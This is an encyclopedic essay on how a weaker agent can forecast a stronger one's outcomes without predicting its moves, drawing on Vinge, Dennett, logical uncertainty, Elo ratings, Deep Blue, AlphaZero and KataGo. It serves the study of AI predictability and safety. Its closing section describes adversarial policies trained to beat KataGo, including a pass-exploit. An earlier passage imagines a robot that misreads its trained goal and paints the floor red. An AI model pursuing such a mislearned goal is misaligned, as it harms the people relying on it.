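# Predicting an agent more capable than oneself without simulating it

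## What can be known about an agent one cannot out-think

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. One agent is more capable than another in a domain if it finds better actions for its goal there than the other can. The less capable agent often has to make a decision that depends on what the more capable one will do, such as whether to play against it or whether to switch it on, but cannot work out in advance what that will be. A patient, for example, cannot foresee which drug a good doctor will choose but still expects to get better. It is hard to say exactly why such an expectation is reasonable, and philosophers, logicians, game theorists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of the answer.

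The patient forecasts a result without forecasting the steps that lead to it. This is called outcome prediction. Action prediction means forecasting the particular steps, such as which drug will be given, at what dose and on what day.

### Vinge's principle

The difficulty is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about something like a human being with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with Vinge's recollection of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, which began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To show a character's brilliant plan, an author has to think of the plan.

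Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Suppose that Ann, a club player, could predict the move a much stronger program would make in every position. She could then make those moves herself and play as well as the program. But the program is stronger than she is, so she cannot predict its move in every position.

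The argument is sound, but it shows only that Ann cannot, with her own resources and in the time she has, predict the program's move correctly in every position. She may still foresee most of the moves. If she attacks the program's queen and the queen has one safe square, she knows where the queen will go. The program is better than Ann because of the positions in which she would guess wrong, and there need not be many of those.

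If a domain is simple and closed enough, however, the weaker party may already know the best play, and then nobody can surpass it. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. The adult may still be unable to predict the machine's exact move, since several moves can be equally good, but this uncertainty does no harm.

The term "Vinge's principle" usually also covers a consequence for anyone who builds agents, which is that they must judge a more capable agent, or approve its design, without knowing exactly what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, were in this position when they decided to run it. An agent that changes its own code is in the same position. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* extends the point to a chess player who wonders whether to think for one more minute. She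 cannot know what she will conclude, or she would not need the minute. She has to believe, on some more abstract ground, that the extra thinking will help her win. Her later self is a successor in the same sense as a newly built machine, and formal work on proofs about successors starts from the same restriction.

### Why one cannot just run the agent

One reader of Arbital's entry objected that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is right in a sense, but that person could then also play as well as Deep Blue. With the paper and the time, she is no longer the less capable party, so the principle still holds. The objection shows that "cannot predict" always means "cannot predict within some limits on time and memory". Simulation, running the agent's own computation or a faithful copy of it, is the method that most often exceeds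 those limits.

How much must it cost? Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, adapts a classic theorem about computing time to answer this. Take all programs that answer yes-or-no questions, number them, and give each a time limit that grows with the length of its input. If a program has not answered by the limit, its silence counts as no. Write $f(d,k)$ for the answer that program $d$ gives to question $k$. Now suppose that some method could work out $f(d,k)$ for every program and every question within the same limit. Then one could build a contrary program $g$ that applies the method and reverses the result:

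$$g(k) = \text{NOT } f(k,k).$$

Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so $g$ also finishes within the limit and is one of the numbered programs. If we give $g$ its own number as the question and the method is correct, then $g(g) = f(g,g)$. But we built $g$ so that $g(g) = \text{NOT } f(g,g)$. This is a contradiction, so no such method exists, and any general way of predicting these programs must sometimes take longer than the programs themselves.

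The words "general" and "sometimes" limit the theorem, which rules out only a single shortcut that works on every agent. Lloyd goes further in the surrounding prose, where he says that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. The proof does not support that for every individual case. A thermostat's behaviour takes little effort to predict, and so does a chess program's play in an ending that the predictor has memorised.

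Memory is a separate obstacle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a player who sits outside a video game, and can hold the whole game in mind, with an agent that lives inside the world it reasons about. The agent inside is smaller than its world, so it has no room for an accurate, detailed model of that world or of any larger agent within it.

A more capable agent cannot fully simulate itself either. A standard programming trick lets a program contain its own source text, but if the program runs that text to learn its own output, the copy reaches the same instruction and starts another copy, and no copy ever returns an answer. Two agents that each run the other to predict it end up in the same infinite loop. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, avoids the loop only because it is not part of any environment it considers. It weighs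 every environment that a computer could produce, and no computer could run AIXI.

### Predicting from goals

Someone who cannot run an agent can still ask what it would make sense for the agent to do. The standard description of this method comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) considers a person who is playing against a chess computer and wants to predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player applies the laws of nature to the machine's circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes that every part does its job. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for this, even for the people who wrote them. From the intentional stance, the player treats the machine as rational, assigns it a goal (checkmate) and some information (where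 the pieces stand), and works out which move would be best given both. "Intentional" is a philosopher's term for states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires, but the player can use this method whether or not the machine really has beliefs.

Dennett points out that this method can fail because the predictor is not as good as the computer at finding the best move. This is Vinge's principle from the predictor's point of view. The intentional stance therefore fails to predict a better player's actions in the very cases where one needs the prediction.

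The intentional stance is better at coarser forecasts. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) observes that in most chess positions many moves are legal but perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them, so the stance narrows the field even when it cannot pick the move. Similarly, nobody can foresee a stock trader's exact orders, but one may be quite sure that the trader will not buy utilities today. Dennett's most telling example is a prediction contest between an ordinary Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both overhear a woman on the telephone with someone who is coming home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner and buying wine on the way. Without knowing anything about the road, the Earthling predicts that a car will pull into the drive with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian reaches the same forecast only by computing every turn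 and near-collision along the way.

*Relative Abstracted Agency* (Audere, 2023), a forum post, offers a finer classification, placing five ways of modelling a target along a spectrum. At one end, the modeller considers only the target's goals and asks which outcomes it would rank highest, as an amateur does when betting on Magnus Carlsen to win a game. Next, the modeller asks what they would do themselves with the target's goals and resources. A competent player does this against a chess engine set to a level she has a small but real chance of beating. The modeller can also adjust that plan for the target's habits, as Kasparov did when he offered Deep Blue material to draw it into slow positional play, which he thought was its weakness. Further along, the modeller stops treating the target as an agent and studies its mechanism, as a biologist studies a jellyfish. At the far end, the modeller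 simulates the target, as AIXI does with everything.

Dennett's 1971 recipe is the second of these, one's own best plan. Relying on goals alone requires less, because the modeller only has to know that the target wants to win and is good at it, not find the winning move. Audere's rule of thumb is to use goals when the target is far more capable than the modeller, and mechanism or simulation when the modeller is more capable. The post also proposes comparing how much the modeller would gain from one bit of information about the target's utility function, the numbers that rank outcomes by the target's preferences, with the gain from one bit about its physical state. The ratio of the first gain to the second is below one for a rock and should be above one for a machine far cleverer than the modeller. A commenter asks how to tell a question about the utility function from one about the physical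 state, and the post has no formal answer, so nobody can compute the ratio yet.

### Agency that depends on who is looking

Abram Demski uses the term Vingean agency for the goals-only end of this spectrum. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He need not share her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as effectively as the best plan he can think of would. He cannot predict what she will do, and he can sharpen his expectations only by learning what is good or bad for her objectives.

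Bob has little use for a separate model of Alice's beliefs. Since he thinks she is mistaken about nothing, he expects her beliefs to match his own on average. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. This holds only in the extreme case where he thinks she makes no mistakes, and once he has seen evidence that she has probably missed, he has to model her beliefs separately again.

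If Bob learns more, or calculates faster, until he can trace each step of Alice's thinking, he no longer needs her goals to predict her. Her Vingean agency has then vanished, although nothing about Alice has changed. Demski gives the example of ants in a kitchen. Somebody who knows how ants find food can explain their path without mentioning a goal, but it is usually easier to think that the ants simply find the food.

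One objector used a helium balloon to argue that this is not a problem for the notion. From density and Archimedes' principle, we can predict that the balloon will rise. With unlimited computing power, we could make the same prediction without using density, by adding up the forces of all the molecules. Nobody concludes from this that density is a flawed concept, since every abstraction becomes unnecessary to someone who can compute the layer beneath it.

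Demski replies that the problem lies in expected-utility theory, the best-developed account of what an agent is. The theory has no clear link to the idea of an agent as something that steers the world towards a result. Demski suspects this is because it describes agents from the viewpoint of someone who can already predict all their choices. That would be like trying to understand entropy with no notion of uncertainty. One could know all about the atoms and still not see what temperature had to do with them. The balloon is a fair objection to anyone who infers that agency is unreal, but it doesn't answer Demski's complaint about the theory.

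Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), a group at Google DeepMind and the University of Alberta, have since defended a broader relativity. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that one can ascribe agency to a system only relative to prior choices, such as where its boundary runs and what counts as really pursuing a goal. Without some such choice, a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Dennett had resisted one version of this conclusion. He considered the objection that superior Martians would see only particles on Earth, and no believers. He answered that they would miss a real pattern, since countless different finger movements all amount to ordering the same shares. The two positions are more compatible than they look, because a goal-based forecast succeeds or fails objectively, even though the need for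 it depends on what else the forecaster can compute.

### What expected-utility theory leaves out

In the standard theory, an agent gives each possible state of the world $s$ a probability $P(s)$, gives the result of each action $a$ in that state a utility $U(a,s)$, and picks the action with the largest value of

$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

One argument for the theory comes from coherence theorems, which derive this rule from conditions on preferences. An agent that violates these conditions can end up worse off by its own standards. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose preferences run in a circle, and who will pay to make a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with and less money.

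The probabilities must obey the usual laws, which give probability 1 to every logical truth. The reasoner must therefore already know every consequence of what it believes, an assumption called logical omniscience. The claim that the billionth digit of π is 7, for example, is either a mathematical truth or a mathematical falsehood, so the theory allows only a probability of 1 or 0. A person who has not done the calculation would say about one in ten, and the theory treats her as irrational. Her uncertainty about the result of a well-defined calculation she has not carried out is called computational uncertainty, or logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, points out that in the classic betting argument for the laws of probability, only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

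Suppose that Bob, in this theory, knows Alice's program and sees the chessboard. Her move follows from these by calculation, so a logically omniscient Bob gives it probability 1 before she makes it. If he knows only that she plays optimally, he works out the optimal policy himself and again knows her move, ties aside. Demski and Garrabrant note that, for a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future actions will be rational is equivalent to knowing one particular policy that it will follow. The theory therefore can't represent the state of mind that Vinge's principle describes, in which Bob trusts Alice's play without knowing her move.

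The theory allows Alice to have more information than Bob, but not to make better use of the same information. If she has seen a card that Bob hasn't, he can be unsure what she will play and still expect her to play well. In chess, both players see the whole board, so they differ only in how well they use that information.

The assumption of omniscience is hard to drop. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Demski and Garrabrant report that if a slightly inconsistent assignment is corrected with each newly proved fact, the probabilities can swing back and forth without ever approaching sensible values. More successful proposals weaken the standard of rationality. *Logical Induction* requires protection only against bets that someone with limited computing power could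 find. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) starts from decisions. Its rational agent has limited means, keeps testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and follows those that deliver the rewards they predict. Oesterheld adds that such a theory is desirable even where computing power is plentiful, because assuming omniscience leads to contradictions if the environment can contain a description of the agent.

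### From unknown actions to unknown outcomes

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could predict those decisions, they could make the same ones and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

This is Vinge's argument again, with the same limits. It is an argument against precise and consistent prediction of specific actions, and Yampolskiy says that statistical forecasts better than chance remain possible. The paper also collects replies from people who think much more is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that the values of a very powerful agent would largely determine what the world ends up looking like, so somebody who knew the values could forecast the world. The physicist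 Michael Nielsen would start from the laws of physics and rule out whatever they forbid. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine of unknown purpose. If it has superconducting cables, an engineer can tell that it moves electricity efficiently and that somebody clever built it for something. Yampolskiy himself cites work on cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, in which the large-scale pattern is predictable even though the details can only be found by running every step.

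All of these replies rest on a point Yampolskiy grants, that someone who cannot predict an agent's actions may still be able to predict the outcome. Yet his paper ends by claiming that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. The proof does not establish this, because it does not show that some harmful outcome is also unpredictable. An argument about chess moves cannot show that, since the weaker player in chess can foresee the outcome. A better argument for the conclusion is the paper's remark that there are endless paths to any desired state of the world and most of them have bad side effects, because a prediction that the agent will win leaves open everything else that happens on the way.

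Predicting outcomes also requires knowing the agent's goal, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, doubt that one can take the goal as given. If a system's utility function only summarizes how the system tends to behave, using it to predict that behavior is circular. If the system picked up its goal in training, an observer may have misread it. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze and later, given red paint, covers the floor with it, because it had learned to like red. An observer could be sure of the goal only if engineers had written it directly into the system, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of that in the kinds of AI now foreseeable.

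They also have an argument against prediction that does not depend on goals. They claim that no intelligent system can be certain of the outcome of its own deliberation in advance. If a simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the outcome early. That would contradict the premise, so no such procedure exists. They admit that the premise rests on intuition, and the conclusion rules out only certainty. People often predict their own choices with high probability; one of the authors' examples is being fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner. When the stakes are high, the authors want probabilistic forecasts with a provable margin of error, but they know of no reliable way to get them for systems likely to be generally intelligent.

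## Predicting the result of a chess game but not the moves

In chess, anyone can put a number on a forecast of the result, because the game has a rating system built for the purpose. Arpad Elo, a physicist, designed it. Each player has a rating that goes up after better results than expected and down after worse ones. If one player's rating is $d$ points above the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score in a game is

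$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. With a gap of 400 points, the power of ten is 1/10, so $E = 1/1.1$, or about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/100, and $E = 1/1.01$, or about 0.99. Every extra 400 points multiplies the odds, $E/(1-E)$, by ten. The formula does not separate wins from draws, so a score of 0.99 could come from 99 wins and a loss in a hundred games, or from 98 wins and two draws.

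Computer-chess lists rate the best engines, such as Stockfish, a little above 3,600. The international chess federation rates the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, at about 2,840. The gap is close to 800 points, so the formula gives the engine an expected score of about 0.99 against him. But the ratings come from separate pools, because engines are rated on games against other engines and Carlsen on games against people. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating would leave the forecasts for games between engines unchanged, but it would change the forecast against Carlsen a lot. Only games between the two pools could establish the true gap, and people now play very few serious games against full-strength engines. The 0.99 is therefore rough, though nobody doubts that the engine would win.

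Comparisons between programs are more reliable. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) reports that chess software had gained more than 700 rating points on equal hardware, which corresponds to an expected score of 0.98 for the newer program. Silver also judged that an engine on a good smartphone would beat Deep Blue quite easily.

Somebody who doesn't know how the knight moves could make all of these forecasts, which require only past results and the assumption that the next game will be like the earlier ones. That assumption can fail, as it did when some superhuman Go programs lost to much weaker opponents.

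### A random player with the same move forecast

A thought experiment on Arbital shows that a forecast of the result can be more than a summary of forecasts of the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, Ann, the club player, writes down a probability for every legal move. She can always do this without systematic error, even if that means giving each of twenty legal moves 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to Ann's probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players in every position. Yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue, while RandomBlue may be easy to beat. If she gives every move 5%, RandomBlue is equally likely to make any legal move, and a beginner could beat it.

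An example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that only two moves in a position deserve attention. Ann is sure that move $x$ gives the player who makes it an expected score of 0.6. Move $z$ is a sacrifice that she cannot calculate to the end. She thinks it works with probability 0.1, giving an expected score of 0.9, and is otherwise a blunder with an expected score of 0.2. She therefore estimates the expected score of $z$ as $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$, and would play $x$ if it were her move.

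A strong player can calculate the sacrifice, and plays $z$ if it works and $x$ if it doesn't. Ann therefore expects to see $z$ one time in ten, and the player's expected score is

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.63.$$

RandomBlue also plays $z$ one time in ten, but its lottery has no connection with whether the sacrifice works. When it plays $z$, the move is worth only 0.27 on average, so its expected score is

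$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.27 = 0.567.$$

| | Strong player | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of playing $z$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected score before the move | 0.63 | 0.567 |
| Ann's estimate of $z$ after the player chooses $z$ | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Ann's estimate of $z$ after the player chooses $x$ | 0.2 | 0.27 |

The list of move probabilities leaves out the connection between which move the player chooses and how good that move is. Ann expects to lose because she believes this connection holds for Deep Blue. If she were logically omniscient, she would not need this belief, because she would already know the move.

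The lower half of the table shows what Ann learns from her opponent's choice. If the strong player plays the sacrifice $z$, she should raise her estimate of it from 0.27 to 0.9, although she still can't see why it works. If the strong player declines to sacrifice, her estimate of $z$ should fall to 0.2, even though nobody played it. She learns nothing about either move from RandomBlue's choice. Seeing $z$ therefore lowers her own expected score from 0.37 to 0.1 against the strong player, but raises it from about 0.43 to 0.73 against RandomBlue.

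Arbital concludes that a very unexpected move from Deep Blue mostly means that it has found something better than Ann thought was available. It can also mean that the obvious move was bad. Suppose that the obvious move $x$ is usually worth 0.6, but one time in ten has a hidden flaw that makes it worth 0.1, and that the alternative is a safe move $y$ worth 0.5. The strong player will play $y$ one time in ten. Its expected score is 0.59 before it moves and 0.5 once Ann has seen $y$, so the surprise is good news for her. Even then, the fact that a strong player chose $y$ is no reason for her to think $y$ is a worse move than she had thought.

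### Instrumental efficiency

In these examples, Ann never has reason to think that the strong player has made a mistake. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* turns this into a definition. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person in a given domain if its strategy always achieves at least as much expected utility, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy that person can think of. Similarly, it is epistemically efficient if the person cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. The usual comparison is to the prices of heavily traded shares. They are often wrong, but anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes a month ahead from public information is almost certainly mistaken.

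Efficiency is a much stronger property than a high rating. A player rated 400 points above Ann scores 0.91 against her on average but may still occasionally make a blunder she can see, whereas an efficient player never makes a mistake she could recognise. According to Arbital, an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient, but a grandmaster with hours to study the position need not. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* adds that people without a computer's help can no longer detect any systematic tendency in a chess engine except playing winning moves. If an engine seems to favour pawn moves, for example, that is because those moves win.

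Few other agents are as free of visible errors as a strong chess program. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom many traders had considered a bad choice for years. The traders could see the error but could not profit from correcting it, so it lasted.

The idea is useful for checking claims about very capable agents. Suppose someone predicts that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible will follow plan X, and a listener thinks of a plan Y that would make more. She has good reason to doubt that the machine will follow X, but she shouldn't conclude that it will follow Y, since a third plan may be better still. If the machine does follow X, either Y had a flaw she missed or X was better than it looked. Ann reasons the same way about the sacrifice.

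One commenter objected that hardly anything interesting depends on a property as strong as efficiency. The commenter argued that a system can raise the same safety problems when it is better than people at some things and worse at others, and that nothing special happens once it is better at everything. Someone replied that efficiency is a plausible result of enough cognitive power, but conceded that people often assume it when a weaker assumption would do. The objection seems right for most arguments about safety. It matters less for someone trying to interpret a strange move, because her conclusion depends on how close to efficient the player is.

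To see how close it has to be, suppose that the strong player always sacrifices when the sacrifice works, but also sacrifices by mistake in a fraction $e$ of the positions where it fails. Once Ann has seen $z$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it works as

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9e}.$$

If $e$ is 0, this is 1 and the sacrifice is worth 0.9, as before. If $e$ is 1/12, it is 4/7 and the sacrifice is worth 0.6, the same as the ordinary move. If the player errs more often than that, Ann should be pleased to see the sacrifice. Even a small error rate lets through many unsound sacrifices, because they are nine times as common as sound ones in this example. A reader of Arbital's entry similarly estimated that a Google Maps route that looks stupid has about a 40% chance of being stupid.

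### What Kasparov made of Deep Blue's moves

Garry Kasparov had to make this kind of judgement in New York in May 1997, and according to a well-known story he got it wrong. Near the end of the first game, which Kasparov was winning, a bug caused Deep Blue to make a rook move that seemed pointless and lost at once. Kasparov could not explain the move and took it as a sign that the machine was calculating far deeper than any person could. Shaken, he lost the second game and then the match. The statistician Nate Silver popularized the story in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012).

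Two of Deep Blue's engineers have confirmed the bug. In the forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, BB+ quotes *Behind Deep Blue*, a book by the machine's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. According to Hsu, the program was going to play a rook move that would have prolonged the game, but on its 44th move it played a different one that lost instantly. He adds that the same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training match, and that a colleague fixed it that night. Murray Campbell, another of the engineers, gave the same account on the radio, saying in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014) that the program switched at the last second to an effectively random move.

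The evidence about Kasparov's reaction is much weaker. Campbell had only heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing the move. He suggested that the move affected the next game, but said he didn't know whether that was true. In the same broadcast, Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, speaking with his permission, said Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and denied that the move affected his later play.

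The retellings do not agree either. In *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Boyd writes that Kasparov decided the machine was trying to tempt him into a long losing line. TIME attributes the glitch to the wrong move, the one in the second game that made him suspect cheating. In *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, Frederic Friedel (2014), who was on Kasparov's team in New York, discusses a film in which Nate Silver calls the move "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". Friedel could have settled the matter, but he only printed old analysis and told readers to judge for themselves.

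*Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat, also counts against the story. It describes an exuberant Kasparov answering questions after the first game and doesn't mention the 44th move. A week after the match, Kasparov named the second game as the decisive one. The bug may have troubled him overnight, and he may have later preferred not to say so, but nobody has produced good evidence of this.

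There is much better evidence that Kasparov overestimated Deep Blue in the second game. At one point, the machine could have won material with its queen, as most programs of the time would have done. Instead it played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov without counterplay. Greengard says Kasparov had set traps of this kind for computers before, and they had always fallen for them. Kasparov found the move so unlike a computer's that he later suggested a person had made it. Schaeffer and Plaat give a more ordinary explanation. Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on the move instead of the usual three, because its first choice looked worse the further it searched. In this case, the strange move was as good as Ann would have supposed.

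Eight moves later, Deep Blue made a real mistake, and Kasparov resigned without testing it. Analysts on the internet soon found that he could have forced a draw by giving check repeatedly. The machine's records, which IBM published in 2000, show that it rated its position as better by about 1.6 pawns. Albert Silver ran the position on a 2014 engine, which lowered the advantage to 0.4 pawns once it had found Kasparov's best reply. A reader of Silver's article disputes the draw, arguing from a deeper search that Kasparov could at best have reached an ending a pawn down, but even then he could have played on.

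Greengard thinks that Kasparov resigned because he assumed the computer would never allow such a draw, and that against a person he would have tried it in case the opponent had miscalculated. Campbell similarly theorizes that Kasparov thought the machine incapable of such a mistake. In Arbital's terms, Kasparov treated Deep Blue as efficient relative to himself. The results did not support this. He had beaten an earlier version 4 to 2 in 1996, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 points in Elo's formula, and he had just won the first game. Even Deep Blue's final 3.5 to 2.5 win in 1997 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 points. Six games are far too few to measure such small differences, but they rule out a gap as large as the one Ann faces.

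### Measuring skill from a single result

A rating needs many games. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that applies to one result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, starts with an agent's preferences and some baseline that says how likely each outcome would be without the agent. He then asks how likely the baseline was to produce an outcome at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one it got. If that probability is $p$, the agent's optimization power is

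$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose that a chess ending requires ten consecutive choices between two moves, and that only one of the 1,024 possible sequences wins. A player who chose by coin toss would win once in 1,024 attempts on average. A player who wins has therefore shown $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits of optimization power. Each additional bit means that the winning fraction of sequences is half as large. The measure does not describe which moves the player made or why, so Ann can apply it to a player whose moves she does not understand.

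The figure depends on the baseline, however. In the same ending, there might be twenty legal moves at each turn, most of them absurd. If the baseline picks at random among all twenty and still only one sequence wins, the same win amounts to about 43 bits. If the baseline is a club player who finds the right move nine times in ten, that player wins about 35% of the time and the win amounts to only 1.5 bits. If the baseline is what Ann expects to happen, knowing that a champion is playing, the win hardly surprises her and the figure is close to zero. To get a useful number, she has to imagine the game without the champion but with everything else unchanged, and the measure doesn't specify how to do that.

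*How to measure optimisation power*, a forum post, raises the difficulty by asking what it means for a result to take "a million random tries" to match. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) addresses it by including the baseline in the definition, as the outcomes one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. This makes the choice of baseline explicit, but someone still has to make it. Chess has no obvious default, since a player may not pass. Elo's system also has a baseline, but it is easier to defend because it consists of the opponents a player actually faced.

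Commenters also object that the measure reflects how rare a result is but doesn't account for how hard it was to find. One compares a climber who walks up the only hill in a landscape with one who finds the highest of many peaks. If the two summits take up the same share of the land, both climbers get the same number of bits, although the second had a harder search. Another notes that the measure leaves out the number of attempts, so a program that tries settings at random until one works may score as well as one that goes straight to the answer. Yudkowsky accepts that impressiveness is more complicated and says he means to measure only the size of the target. He also grants that for most real problems nobody can calculate the number of bits.

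Whether a result is evidence of an optimizer depends on how likely the actual result is with the optimizer and without it. Yudkowsky argues that a highly optimized result is strong evidence that some optimizer produced it. A commenter correctly objects with the case of a 10-bit result where any optimizer that might be present would have reached at least 100 bits. Chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 times, but an optimizer would have done far better, so the result is evidence that no optimizer was at work. Similarly, if a program that is supposed to be the world's best chess engine barely draws with a beginner, its owner should suspect a bug, even though random moves would have done worse.

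### Teaching grandmasters to find AlphaZero's moves

A weaker player can also get better at predicting the moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with top grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The researchers looked for ideas in its play that people do not already have, then tested whether the grandmasters could learn them from examples.

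They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, since such positions should involve something the program learned late. AlphaZero explores many continuations when it considers a move, and the researchers compared its internal activity along the continuation it preferred with its activity along ones it rejected. They looked for directions in that activity that used as few components as possible and along which the preferred line scored higher at every step, and they called each such direction a concept.

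Most of these concepts were not useful for teaching. To test them, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games accounted for them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

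Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They were given no names or descriptions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores directly measure how well the grandmasters predicted its moves.

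| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). These figures are weak evidence of how often a grandmaster can predict AlphaZero in an ordinary game, because the researchers picked the puzzles to be hard and unfamiliar.

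All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small given their own counts. Eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. It is still unlikely to be due to chance alone, but this is much less certain than the reported error implies.

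After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway. They had a control for it when they trained the early version of AlphaZero, which improved less from studying random positions from AlphaZero's games than from studying positions chosen for a concept. They had no such control for the grandmasters, and they call the study a proof of concept.

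In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, where it provoked a pawn move by Black, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, which justified the apparent waste of time. Several moves later, White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would have lost with the pawn on its original square. The whole line makes the reason for the first move clear, but a player who saw only that move would have had to take it on trust, as Ann does.

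Some good moves may have reasons that players' existing terms can't express. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a different chess network of grandmaster strength. The early layers encoded these ideas with up to 85% accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the quality of its play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Schut and colleagues avoided the need for shared terms by teaching grandmasters with examples alone, but the grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in 27 of the 51 new puzzles they were given afterwards.

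## Superhuman Go programs that lost to weaker opponents

Most forecasts about a more capable agent are based on the inference that it will win because it is stronger. The best-known counterexample comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself, and no human professional could expect to beat it on equal terms. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program that plays Go at a beginner's level but beat KataGo 97% of the time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

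### An attacker that plays Go badly

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Its strength depends on the number of visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman above about 128 visits, and that with 512 it would be rated more than 600 points above the world's top player. In their main tests, it used 4,096 visits.

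The attacker learned by playing about a million games against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its losses. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not see the numbers inside the network. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers started the attacker against early, weak versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. Training the attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

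The first attacker they trained won by getting KataGo to pass when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker more points, then passing too, which ended the game. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple ban on early passing stopped it. The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program.

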